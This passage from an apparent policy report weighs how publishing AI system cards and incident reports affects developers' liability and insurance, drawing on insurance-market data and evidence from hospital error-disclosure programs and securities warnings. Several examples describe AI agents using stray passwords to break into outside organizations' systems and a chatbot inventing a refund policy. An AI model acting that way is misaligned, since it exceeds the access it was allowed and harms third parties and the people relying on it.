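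Developers' publications do contribute to broader insurance research. AIUC used public data, including developers' own trust and safety disclosures, to compare the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, its incident index roughly doubled each year, while its use index grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the total number of incidents, which is what insurers pay for, roughly quadrupled.

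Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period, and that the index combines very different kinds of incident. A falling incident rate also might not reduce total losses if each incident cost more. They think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with recent lawsuits over deaths.

### Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks

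In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that the usual tests of AI models are a poor basis for insurance. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re identified five problems:

- Benchmarks measure performance, but a model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that lead to lawsuits.
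- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Competition over a narrow set of tests makes models more alike, so they may fail in the same ways.
- The tests don't measure whether one failure would hit many policyholders at once.
- Users can give a model an effectively unlimited variety of inputs, which no fixed set of safeguards can cover.

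When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, their scores also differ too little for an underwriter to tell which company is likelier to have a claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test.

Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the report criticized this decision too. Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, asked what happens when developers keep their most capable models from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them. His answer, quoted in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), was that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

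That goes too far, because the underwriter in the first example knew almost nothing about the model and still quoted $4.5 million. Gallagher Re itself expects uncertainty to produce higher premiums, narrower cover or both, which is a more modest claim and fits the arithmetic. Restricted release also doesn't always prevent outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Mythos and found that it performed strongly on offensive hacking tasks. But that result is mostly evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, and much weaker evidence of how often it would make a costly mistake for an honest customer.

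Restriction leaves outsiders with less evidence beyond the developer's own documents, so an underwriter has to rely on a system card written by the company that wants the insurance. Pocock also worries that without better evaluation, insurers will treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. More customers would then choose the same few models, which would increase the risk of correlated losses.

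Better testing need not be expensive. Gallagher Re reported that running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Artificial Analysis, the research firm that compiles the set, also has an index that scores models on how often they invent facts. An underwriter would still have to work out how such a score relates to the number and cost of claims.

In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, insurance consultant Joerg Proeve wrote that he had seen no public demonstration of that link. His market survey describes no case in which a system card changed a quote, but this may have happened in private, since insurers rarely publish their reasoning.

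### Capacity and correlated losses

Others in the industry think the main problem is capacity, the amount of loss that insurers have the capital to cover. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million next year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer needs only a fairly modest reserve.

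Now suppose all 1,000 policyholders rely on the same model, and their losses happen only if that model has a serious fault. The chance of a fault is 1% a year. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one. To cover that year, it needs $1 billion of its own or from a reinsurer. More information about the probability wouldn't help, because the insurer already knows it exactly.

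AI losses are likely to fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. They also point out that each developer offers several models that fail in different ways and that many companies can switch providers during an outage, both of which limit the danger. But switching doesn't reduce harm that a faulty model has already caused.

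Rosanes reports industry estimates that one technology provider's outage in November 2025 caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses. Existing AI policies are small by comparison. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth."

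OpenAI had obtained as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a report described by Semafor in October 2025, although accounts of the figure conflicted. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, 30 times Munich Re's maximum. Its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These are hard to insure, however well the insurer understands the model.

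Anthropic describes the same shortage in its registration statement. It told investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, that the market for AI insurance is "nascent and evolving," as quoted by National Law Review, and that the company may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Risk factors alone would be weak evidence of a shortage, but Lewin-Smith agrees that there is one, even though he sells AI insurance and would presumably like to sell more.

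The think tank CSIS takes the opposite view in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The paper calls information asymmetry, in which the policyholder knows more than the insurer, the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It argues that the other obstacles become easier to deal with once insurers can see what they are covering. It relies on a widely used list of nine tests of insurability and reports that generative AI clearly fails three. One concerns information, but another concerns the maximum possible loss, which better information might do little to reduce.

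CSIS says insurers can't see which models their policyholders use, what they use them for, or whether the controls policyholders describe exist. System cards mostly lack this information, and developers could publish far more about their models without providing it.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Cristian Trout, lead author of the AIUC report, argues that people make too much of missing data. He notes that every new risk starts without a claims history, and that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear power plant. Early nuclear insurers had very little data, but they estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout is more concerned about how quickly AI changes and how few insurers want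 to cover a catastrophe.

Each view is right about part of the market. For a bank that wants $10 million of cover for its AI agent, lack of information is probably the main obstacle, and better tests could lower the price. For a developer that wants $5 billion of cover against a catastrophe, the main obstacle is capital. Information can help there too, by reducing the reserve a cautious insurer holds. But it can also lead insurers to withdraw if they learn how many of their policyholders depend on one model.

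### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most insurers have never asked these questions about AI. In the Wall Street Journal report, Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policies covering it neither mention AI nor exclude it. A system card therefore has no obvious way to affect the price of those policies.

In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. They come from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each form removes:

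- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy when they arise from generative AI. (Personal and advertising injury includes defamation.)
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

The words "arising out of" make these exclusions broad. According to another National Law Review article, AI need not be the only cause of a loss, so an insurer and its customer may dispute whether AI contributed enough to it. Berkley, a specialty insurer, has a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute". It could apply to claims over almost any actual or alleged use of AI, including AI inside ordinary office software.

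Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. These numbers overstate how much cover insurers have removed, because approval only lets an insurer use an exclusion. AIG, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

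Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer insisted on them. Marsh has a commercial reason to oppose exclusions, because brokers earn money by placing insurance, but its clients would have the same complaint.

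A few specialists openly cover AI, and they mostly rely on their own assessments instead of published ones. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 and pays if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. AIUC puts an AI agent through thousands of simulated attacks before certifying it, and the insurer Beazley carries the risk. Testudo relies on data about AI lawsuits, so a developer's publications could affect its prices if they help plaintiffs win.

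Proeve objects that an evaluation isn't independent if the evaluator also sells the insurance. Trout and colleagues reply that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an ordinary auditor has much less at stake. That gives insurers a good reason to test carefully. The testing doesn't help outsiders much, though, because an insurer has little reason to share the results with competitors or the public.

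The larger market still uses older methods. Technology companies can buy a standard errors and omissions policy, which covers losses that their products or services cause to customers, and add a clause on AI. According to Proeve, insurers price these policies on revenue, number of employees, type of business and past claims, without testing the AI. Publishing an excellent safety record therefore doesn't lower a developer's premium.

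Customers often can't tell what their policies cover either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, clauses and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately used marketing pages, regulatory filings and press reports to judge whether the insurer expressly covered the threat, excluded it, left the question open, or took no public position. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence and chose the more cautious answer if doubt remained.

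Leung and colleagues found that insurers were dividing up AI risks by type. Munich Re emphasized models that become less accurate over time, Armilla emphasized invented facts, and Coalition emphasized fake video and audio. Leung and colleagues concluded that the only truly new problem for insurers was dependence on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. This conclusion supports the argument about correlated losses.

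The study probably overstates how much cover exists. If an insurer's website said that a product covered invented facts, the coders counted that as express cover without seeing the contract, which is what a court would look at. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count of covered threats an upper limit.

### Whether insurance makes developers more careful

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the company's mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. Trout wrote the article with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI. He now works at AIUC, which did not fund it.

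His answer depends on how careful the company would be without insurance. Where customers already avoid dangerous products, insurance adds little. Insurers can do more about catastrophic risks. A developer racing its rivals may neglect these because most victims wouldn't be customers and the damage could exceed what it can pay. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would want to inspect the company's safeguards.

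This doesn't happen automatically. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, which would set standards and inspect its members. He would have governments require catastrophe cover if the developers didn't arrange it themselves. He would also bar a developer from meeting that requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, because a subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its parent.

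Trout's history of insurance is useful evidence that insurers do more than pay claims, but it doesn't separate their influence from other causes. For example, he credits insurers with part of the improvement in nuclear safety, but regulators and plant operators were working on the same problem at the time. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom he cites as skeptics, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

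Trout admits that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by an insurer have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then can't learn from the attack. Trout therefore favors compulsory disclosure, including California's SB 53, because insurers have less to gain from hiding incidents that companies must report by law.

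### What publication does to insurance already bought

Suppose the developer already has a policy for the calendar year 2027, rather than buying a new one. In March, it publishes a finding that its agent uses stray passwords, and in June the agent damages a supplier's system. The insurer can usually raise the price only at renewal, unless the policy says otherwise. But it may look for a reason not to pay the claim, and the publication date will matter.

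The insurer will first check what the developer told it before the policy began. A company applying for insurance in California must disclose the important facts it knows that the insurer has no means of finding out. If it leaves one out, even by accident, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, treating it as though it never existed. If the developer had the test result in December and kept it from the insurer, publishing it in March reveals the omission. If it had published the result before applying, it could argue that an insurer specializing in AI should have seen it.

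Much AI insurance comes from the Lloyd's market in London, and English law requires a business to present its risks to insurers in a reasonably clear and accessible way. A developer may not meet this requirement if it sends an underwriter a 300-page system card without pointing out an alarming passage.

Many policies also contain a prior-knowledge clause, which excludes claims arising from something the policyholder knew about before the policy began, if a reasonable person would have expected it to lead to a claim. These clauses are common in errors and omissions, cyber, and directors' and officers' policies, which usually cover claims made during the policy year even if the events happened earlier.

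A general statement that a model sometimes uses stray passwords probably isn't specific enough to trigger the clause, because it doesn't identify an event or a likely plaintiff. Anthropic's four break-ins are more likely to trigger it, since each involved a real organization that might sue. A developer in that position can often protect itself by telling its current insurer about the incident before the policy expires, so that a later claim falls under that policy. If it publishes an incident report but doesn't notify the insurer, it may lose cover under both the old policy and the new one.

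The narrower known-loss rule prevents a company from insuring a loss that it already knows has happened, such as a fire that is still burning. The leading California case is *Montrose v. Admiral* (1995). Montrose made the pesticide DDT, and its waste contaminated land. Before Admiral's first policy began, the federal government had told Montrose that it might be responsible for pollution at a waste site. Admiral argued that this made the loss a known one. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because it was still uncertain whether Montrose would have to pay.

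The ruling favors a developer that publishes a risk, because a system card describes harm that might happen, whereas Montrose had been officially warned about pollution that already existed. But after the ruling, insurers added a clause to the standard general liability policy that excludes injury or damage the policyholder knew about before the policy began, including any continuation of it. It could apply if a developer knows that a chatbot has already harmed a particular user and the harm continues into the new policy year, but it would not apply if the developer knows only that the chatbot could harm someone.

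General liability policies also exclude injury that the policyholder expected or intended. Dana's developer knew about the 8% failure rate and had millions of users, so its insurer could argue that the developer practically knew somebody would get hurt. Courts differ on how certain the harm must be, but by the same argument a bus company would have no cover for accidents, even though it buys insurance because it knows its drivers will have them. The insurer's case is stronger if the developer knew that a specific group of users was being harmed and did nothing.

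The National Law Review article on exclusions mentions a related argument: an insurer may argue that harm from AI was not an accident because the company deployed the AI on purpose. General liability policies cover an "occurrence," which usually means an accident. Courts have reason to be skeptical of this argument too, since companies sell almost every product on purpose. An insurer could quote a published warning in support, but the argument would still have this flaw.

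Publication can also affect insurance cover for a developer's customers. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. It contrasts this with Anthropic's admission that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior." An insurer could quote that admission when rejecting a claim from a company that uses Claude. The company could reply that controlling a system and explaining it are different things, but it would do better to ask for clearer wording before buying the policy.

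Fear of such disputes discourages companies from telling insurers about problems. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny directors' and officers' cover because of a safety issue reported inside a company. He saw this as a way to give a voluntary industry agreement more force. Proeve says policyholders already resist sharing internal data for this reason. Some insurers would rather not have the data either, because they may be sued if they find a weakness and do nothing.

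Insurance also changes the earlier calculation about the stray-password result, which assumed a 10% chance of a lawsuit and a 50% chance that discovery exposes a hidden result. Suppose an insurer pays all the ordinary damages. California does not allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so the developer must still pay the $60 million itself if a court punishes it for hiding the result. The table leaves out the premium.

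| | Expected cost of withholding | Expected cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $6.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Insurer pays ordinary damages | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Insurer pays, but rescinds the policy if it learns that the developer hid the result from it | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |

With insurance, publishing and withholding the result cost the developer the same, because the insurer pays the extra ordinary damages that publication brings. If the developer also hides the result from its insurer, it risks paying the full $100 million itself, and publishing becomes clearly cheaper. But the developer owes the duty to disclose only to its insurer, so it could keep its cover by sharing the result only with its underwriter, in confidence. A plaintiff might later obtain that correspondence through discovery.

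## What happened to claims when hospitals disclosed errors

The calculations about the stray-password result use invented figures, but real figures are available from hospitals that began telling patients about medical errors and then counted the claims. These hospitals used communication-and-resolution programs, in which a hospital investigates an injury, explains it to the patient, apologizes if its care was at fault, and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims*, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) contrast this approach with the common American practice, in which defense lawyers advise doctors not to discuss a case with the patient, the hospital or even colleagues.

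### Why researchers expected more claims

Only 2% to 3% of people injured by medical errors ask for money, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the research for Jotwell in 2019. Some of the rest don't know that an error caused their injury, so a hospital that tells them may prompt claims against itself. David Studdert and colleagues modeled this problem in 2007, weighing the patients who would decide not to claim because the hospital was honest against those who would claim only because it had told them.

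When most injured patients would not otherwise claim, disclosing errors can increase total claims even if it dissuades many of those who would. Suppose errors injure 1,000 patients, and 25 of them would normally claim. The hospital starts telling all 1,000 what happened, and 10 of the 25 decide not to claim because it was candid. If 2% of the other 975 decide to claim, that adds about 20 claims, and the total rises from 25 to about 35. Even if all 25 decided not to claim, claims from 2.6% of the other 975 would bring the total back to 25.

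Studdert and colleagues called disclosure "an improbable risk management strategy" in the title of their paper. They concluded that it might raise liability costs, according to Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*. However, a hospital with more claims doesn't necessarily pay more in total. For example, 35 claims cost less than 25 if the average claim costs at least 29% less. A hospital that admits fault early might lower its average cost per claim by spending less on lawyers and settling before the patient gets angry.

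### The Lexington veterans' hospital

In 1987, the Veterans Affairs Medical Center in Lexington, Kentucky, adopted a policy of disclosing all errors. Kraman and Hamm (1999) described the policy and its results in *Risk management*. According to California Healthline's *MEDICAL MISTAKES*, they compared the hospital's total liability payments from 1990 to 1996 with those of 35 similar veterans' hospitals, and only six paid less.

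Lexington was also in the top quarter of veterans' hospitals for number of claims filed, according to *John M Eisenberg patient safety awards*, an article on the hospital's program. Disclosure would produce this combination of many claims and low payments if, as in the example above, it brought in extra claims but made each one much cheaper. The combination doesn't prove that disclosure was the cause. The comparison began three years after the policy did, so it can't show whether Lexington already had many claims or low payments before 1987.

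Notes by the law firm Patrick Malone Law on a presentation about the Lexington hospital give some idea of how it kept costs down. Staff suggested that patients hire a lawyer so that they wouldn't later feel cheated. According to the notes, the hospital negotiated more than 170 settlements from 1987 to 2003 and took only three cases to trial. Its settlements averaged $16,000, while settlements before trial at veterans' hospitals nationally averaged $98,000 in 2000. The notes also give the hospital's mean payment as $36,000, which is hard to reconcile with the $16,000, so these amounts are only a rough guide.

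Lexington's low total is better evidence than its low average. If the hospital paid many patients with minor injuries who would have received nothing elsewhere, its average would fall even if it paid as much as other hospitals for serious injuries.

Lexington's legal position was also unusual. Patients injured at a veterans' hospital have to sue the federal government, without a jury, and cannot win punitive damages. Private hospitals and AI developers risk more by admitting an error.

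### The University of Michigan

The University of Michigan Health System began its disclosure program in July 2001. When an internal investigation found an error, the health system admitted fault and offered compensation. When it found no error, it explained why and defended the claim if necessary. By February 2003, it had fully linked the program to its patient safety work.

Kachalia and colleagues studied 1,131 claims that patients or the health system raised between July 1995 and September 2007. The table compares the rates of claims and lawsuits and the monthly costs before July 2001 with those after February 2003. The other rows compare results before and after July 2001.

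| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Average monthly liability cost per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Share of closed claims that received compensation | 50.5% | 42.8% |

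Claims fell by 36%, lawsuits by 65% and costs by 59%. Most of the improvement came from fewer lawsuits. Claims that never became lawsuits fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance.

Recent claims had less time to turn into lawsuits, which could have made the program look better than it was. Kachalia and colleagues checked this by assuming that every open claim would become a lawsuit. The health system's yearly rate would still have fallen from 38.8 lawsuits before the program to 22.6 after it began.

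These results don't directly test Studdert's prediction, because the health system didn't record whether a patient or its own staff had started each claim. Kachalia and colleagues tried to count the lawsuits that disclosure had caused but couldn't do so reliably. Disclosure may have prompted some patients to sue while other changes prevented a larger number of lawsuits. The figures do show that a hospital can run such a program while its total claims and costs fall.

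Disclosure may not account for the whole fall in claims, because reported claims also fell across Michigan from 2000 to 2007, according to state data that came largely from commercial insurers of individual doctors. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospitals that could separate the program's effect from this general decline. A 1994 Michigan law that capped some malpractice damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing is unlikely to be the main explanation, since it predates the study and the health system's claim rate stayed flat from 1995 to 2001.

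The health system's actuaries, working from its earlier claims and outside conditions, had forecast that the claim rate would stay about the same through 2008. The actual rate was more than 25% lower, and total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below the forecast. This suggests that something changed at Michigan, but that inference depends on the forecast's assumptions about the rest of the state.

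The program also changed several things at once. Staff investigated injuries more thoroughly and used the findings to improve care, which may have prevented some injuries. The health system refused to settle claims it thought baseless, which may have discouraged lawyers from bringing them. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that such programs exist to improve care, not to reduce lawsuits. Boothman worked at Michigan and co-wrote the 2010 study, so he is not a neutral judge of the program. But if he is right about its purpose, safer care could account for much of the savings.

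Michigan's staff kept reporting errors internally under its policy of admitting them to patients, despite the worry that openness makes staff stop writing things down. They reported 2,660 incidents and concerns in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. Part of the increase probably came from encouraging staff to report, and laws that keep some patient safety records out of court may have made them more willing.

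### The Massachusetts hospitals

Massachusetts tried a similar program, which hospitals there called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution). As Engstrom describes it, a hospital investigated internally when there was evidence of significant harm to a patient. If the investigators found negligence, the hospital referred the case to its insurer. After the insurer's review, the hospital met the patient and family, with their lawyer if they wanted one, and could offer any combination of an explanation, an apology, cancelled medical bills and compensation.

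*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results, which covered six hospitals from 2013 to 2015. Of the events that entered the program, 91% didn't qualify for compensation. The median payment for the rest was $75,000, and only 5% of all events led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. That is higher than the 2% to 3% of people hurt by errors who normally seek compensation, but the two groups differ too much for a fair comparison. The program covered serious harm, which makes people more likely to claim, but also many cases without negligence.

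Medical Xpress (2017) compared the $75,000 with a national median of about $225,000. The national figure covers lawsuits that plaintiffs won, while the hospitals were making offers to people who mostly hadn't sued. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the hospitals saved.

A later study was stronger because it included comparison hospitals. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared trends at four hospitals during the program's first four and a half years with trends at similar hospitals without it. The trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four hospitals. The program made no significant difference to the other trends, including time to resolution, and no hospital's trends got worse.

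LeCraw and colleagues accept that such programs can work, and LeCraw has studied one in Tennessee, but they think this study doesn't show it. They reanalyzed the published estimates, mainly for one of the academic medical centers, and made three criticisms.

The first concerns how the researchers compared the two groups. At the medical center, the quarterly trend in defense costs changed by −0.131 after the program began, which was too large to attribute to chance. At the comparison hospitals it changed by −0.058, which could have been chance. Both trends moved in the same direction, so the right question is whether one moved more than the other. The original researchers instead treated the medical center as having improved and the comparison hospitals as not having improved. LeCraw and colleagues calculated that, if there were no real difference between the groups, a gap as large as the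 one observed would still appear about one time in four for defense costs and one time in seven for new claims. Researchers don't normally treat either result as evidence of an effect.

They also found that the medical center's compensation costs were already falling before the program started, while those of the comparison hospitals were roughly flat. That makes the comparison hospitals a poor guide to what would have happened at the center without the program.

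The third criticism is the most serious for anyone worried about liability. According to LeCraw and colleagues, the medical center's compensation costs roughly tripled relative to the other hospitals when the program began, then declined from that higher level. They estimated that, even during the decline, costs remained at least twice what they would have been without the program.

But LeCraw and colleagues didn't have the underlying data and couldn't calculate an accurate margin of error for these estimates. Four of the original researchers argued in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues, 2023) that the approach was inappropriate for the questions they had studied and produced inaccurate results. Their critics noted in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023) that the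 four had also written that they hadn't intended a causal analysis. Outsiders can't settle the argument because the data agreement doesn't let them see the data.

If the jump was real, timing may explain part of it. When a hospital refers negligent injuries to its insurer without waiting for patients to complain, claims that would have arrived over several years arrive early. But that should raise costs only temporarily, and LeCraw and colleagues estimated that costs stayed higher for the whole period. A lasting rise would fit Studdert's prediction better, because the hospital would be paying people who would otherwise never have known to ask. The Massachusetts study therefore can't rule out higher costs, although many supporters of disclosure cite it as if it did.

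### Apology laws

Many US states have tried to encourage openness by changing the rules of evidence. A patient can normally use a doctor's apology in court because it is the defendant's own statement. Apology laws prevent this, although many protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault.

Ho and Liu studied state apology laws using the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments. According to the summary of their work in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, 36 states had passed these laws, and payments in those states were 13% lower, a difference of $32,342 per case. But McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that the laws didn't reduce malpractice risk.

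Both findings can be right. The federal data bank contains only cases that ended in a payment, so it can't show whether more patients sued and lost. Extra claims can also look like savings in this data, because small payments lower the average. Suppose a state has 10 payments a year averaging $200,000, for a total of $2 million. Five more patients with minor injuries then learn of errors through apologies and receive $80,000 each. The average payment falls to $160,000, but the total rises to $2.4 million.

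An apology law also does much less than a hospital program. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* cites van Dijck's view that a full apology has three parts: regret, an admission of fault, and an action to repair the harm, such as compensation. A doctor who says only "I'm sorry this happened" expresses only regret. The patient may suspect an error but doesn't know what went wrong and has no offer of compensation, so seeing a lawyer is the obvious next step. In the programs, the hospital explains what happened and pays if it was at fault, so the patient has less need to sue.

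Some patients settle for an explanation and an apology, without payment. LeCraw told InterCare's *Can Communication and Resolution Programs Prevent ED Malpractice Lawsuits* that hospitals resolved 43% of cases involving medical errors by apology alone. About 60% of those patients had lawyers, so most of them weren't simply unaware that they could ask for money. But the apologies came from a program that also investigated and explained the errors, so the figure doesn't show that the bare apology a state law protects would work.

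### Premiums and fairness to patients

Nobody seems to have shown that disclosure lowers malpractice premiums. A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, lists three studies of resolution programs or apology laws with favorable results on "claims costs, or premiums" and a fourth with an unclear result. The review groups claims costs with premiums, so it doesn't show whether any insurer lowered its premiums.

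The two best-known disclosure programs can't show whether disclosing errors persuades an outside underwriter that a hospital is a better risk, because neither had to persuade one. The federal government pays claims against veterans' hospitals itself, and Michigan insured its staff through a captive, an insurance company set up to cover its parent organization.

Michigan's liability costs became steadier as well as lower. In the middle half of months, they ranged from $3.24 to $21.48 per $1,000 of revenue before the program and from $1.16 to $9.31 afterward. For an underwriter, the steadier costs would justify a smaller risk load, in addition to the reduction for lower expected losses. An insurer would probably want several years of such figures before reducing its price, but a hospital that starts disclosing errors may face extra claims immediately.

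Lower payments may not be good for patients. Michigan compensated about 53 claims a year before its program and 32 afterward. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that fewer injuries may have occurred, or that some patients were satisfied with honesty and an apology. Patients may instead have accepted too little. According to a 2015 *Letter to the Editor* in the Wall Street Journal, Kraman, who founded the Lexington program, came to believe that most later programs greatly shortchange patients. The letter came from critics of the programs, but his complaint is plausible because a hospital that has just investigated an injury knows much more about the case than an injured person without a lawyer.

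Hospitals may also disclose selectively. Engstrom notes research suggesting that some follow their programs only part of the time once researchers stop watching. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025) reports that organizations implement the programs inconsistently, and that hospitals and clinicians worry about the legal and reputational risks of measuring them. The published results come from institutions committed enough to run a program and let researchers study it, so an average hospital might do worse.

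### How far the hospital results apply to AI

The hospitals told a known patient privately about an error after an injury, whereas a system card is public and usually published before anyone gets hurt. If Dana's developer publishes its 8% failure rate, Dana learns nothing about her own case and receives no offer, while her lawyer gets evidence. The card has the drawback Studdert and colleagues predicted but lacks the features of the Michigan program that may have kept costs down. The hospital studies are therefore poor evidence that publishing system cards reduces liability.

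The hospital findings are more useful for judging what a developer should do after an incident. Suppose a developer learns from its logs that its agent entered the systems of 100 organizations. If it says nothing, ten of them will find out and sue, at a cost of $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If it instead tells all 100, helps them fix the damage and pays each $15,000, it spends $1.5 million, assuming that everyone accepts. If fair compensation averages $25,000, it spends $2.5 million, which is $500,000 more than if it had said nothing.

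The answer changes if more of the victims would find out anyway. If 20 organizations would, silence costs $4 million and disclosure is cheaper even at $25,000 each. Disclosure is less likely to save hospitals money because so few injured patients file claims. The calculation may favor disclosure more for a developer whose agent has left obvious damage. A developer whose agents entered systems unnoticed is closer to the hospital's position and can't assume that telling the victims will save money.

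A developer would also find it hard to copy some parts of the programs. A hospital knows who its patients are and has their medical records. A chatbot's developer may have the conversation but not know that the user was later hospitalized. The developer could investigate once Dana complained, but it couldn't easily find others like her.

With AI, responsibility is also often harder to assign. At Michigan, one institution employed nearly all the doctors, owned the insurer and settled in its own name, so it could admit an error without first negotiating with anyone else. If an AI agent damages a supplier's system, the developer may blame the customer's weak security, while the customer may blame the model. Each may have an insurer that forbids it to admit fault without permission. A disclosure program may still be possible. LeCraw has studied one at a hospital system whose doctors weren't employees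 and had separate insurance, according to Sorry Works!'s *Interviews with Disclosure & Apology Leaders*. But a developer would need to agree in advance with its insurers and large customers on who investigates and who pays.

A surgical error usually injures one patient, and the hospital can decide what to offer that person. One fault in a widely used AI model could injure thousands, and an offer to the first of them might set a minimum for the rest. Michigan's savings came from handling individual cases well, and no hospital in these studies had to admit the same error to thousands of people at once.

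## What disclosure did to lawsuits and premiums in securities and data breach cases

A public company's warning of bad results is closer to a system card than a hospital's private apology to one patient is, because it reaches all the shareholders at once and they can sue together. Earnings warnings are also easier to study, because the bad news is quantified and companies that warn can be compared with others in the same position that stay silent. Data breaches provide a second body of evidence. US states began requiring companies to report them in 2003, when insurers knew very little about what they cost.

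### Why warnings look dangerous

US public companies report earnings every three months. A manager who learns mid-quarter that profits will fall short can warn investors or wait for the scheduled announcement. Either way, the share price will probably drop, and shareholders may sue, alleging that the company hid the problem.

In 1994 the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner published a study of 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. On average, they made one voluntary disclosure for every ten quarterly announcements. But 25% of companies with very bad news warned of it, while only 6% of those with very good news announced it early, according to the summary in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk* (Billings and Cedergren, 2015). Skinner thought managers feared lawsuits and hoped a warning would protect them.

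Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that companies made voluntary disclosures more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that didn't. He attributed this pattern to bad news rather than to the disclosures, because managers have more reason to warn when the news is worse, and worse news is what gets companies sued.

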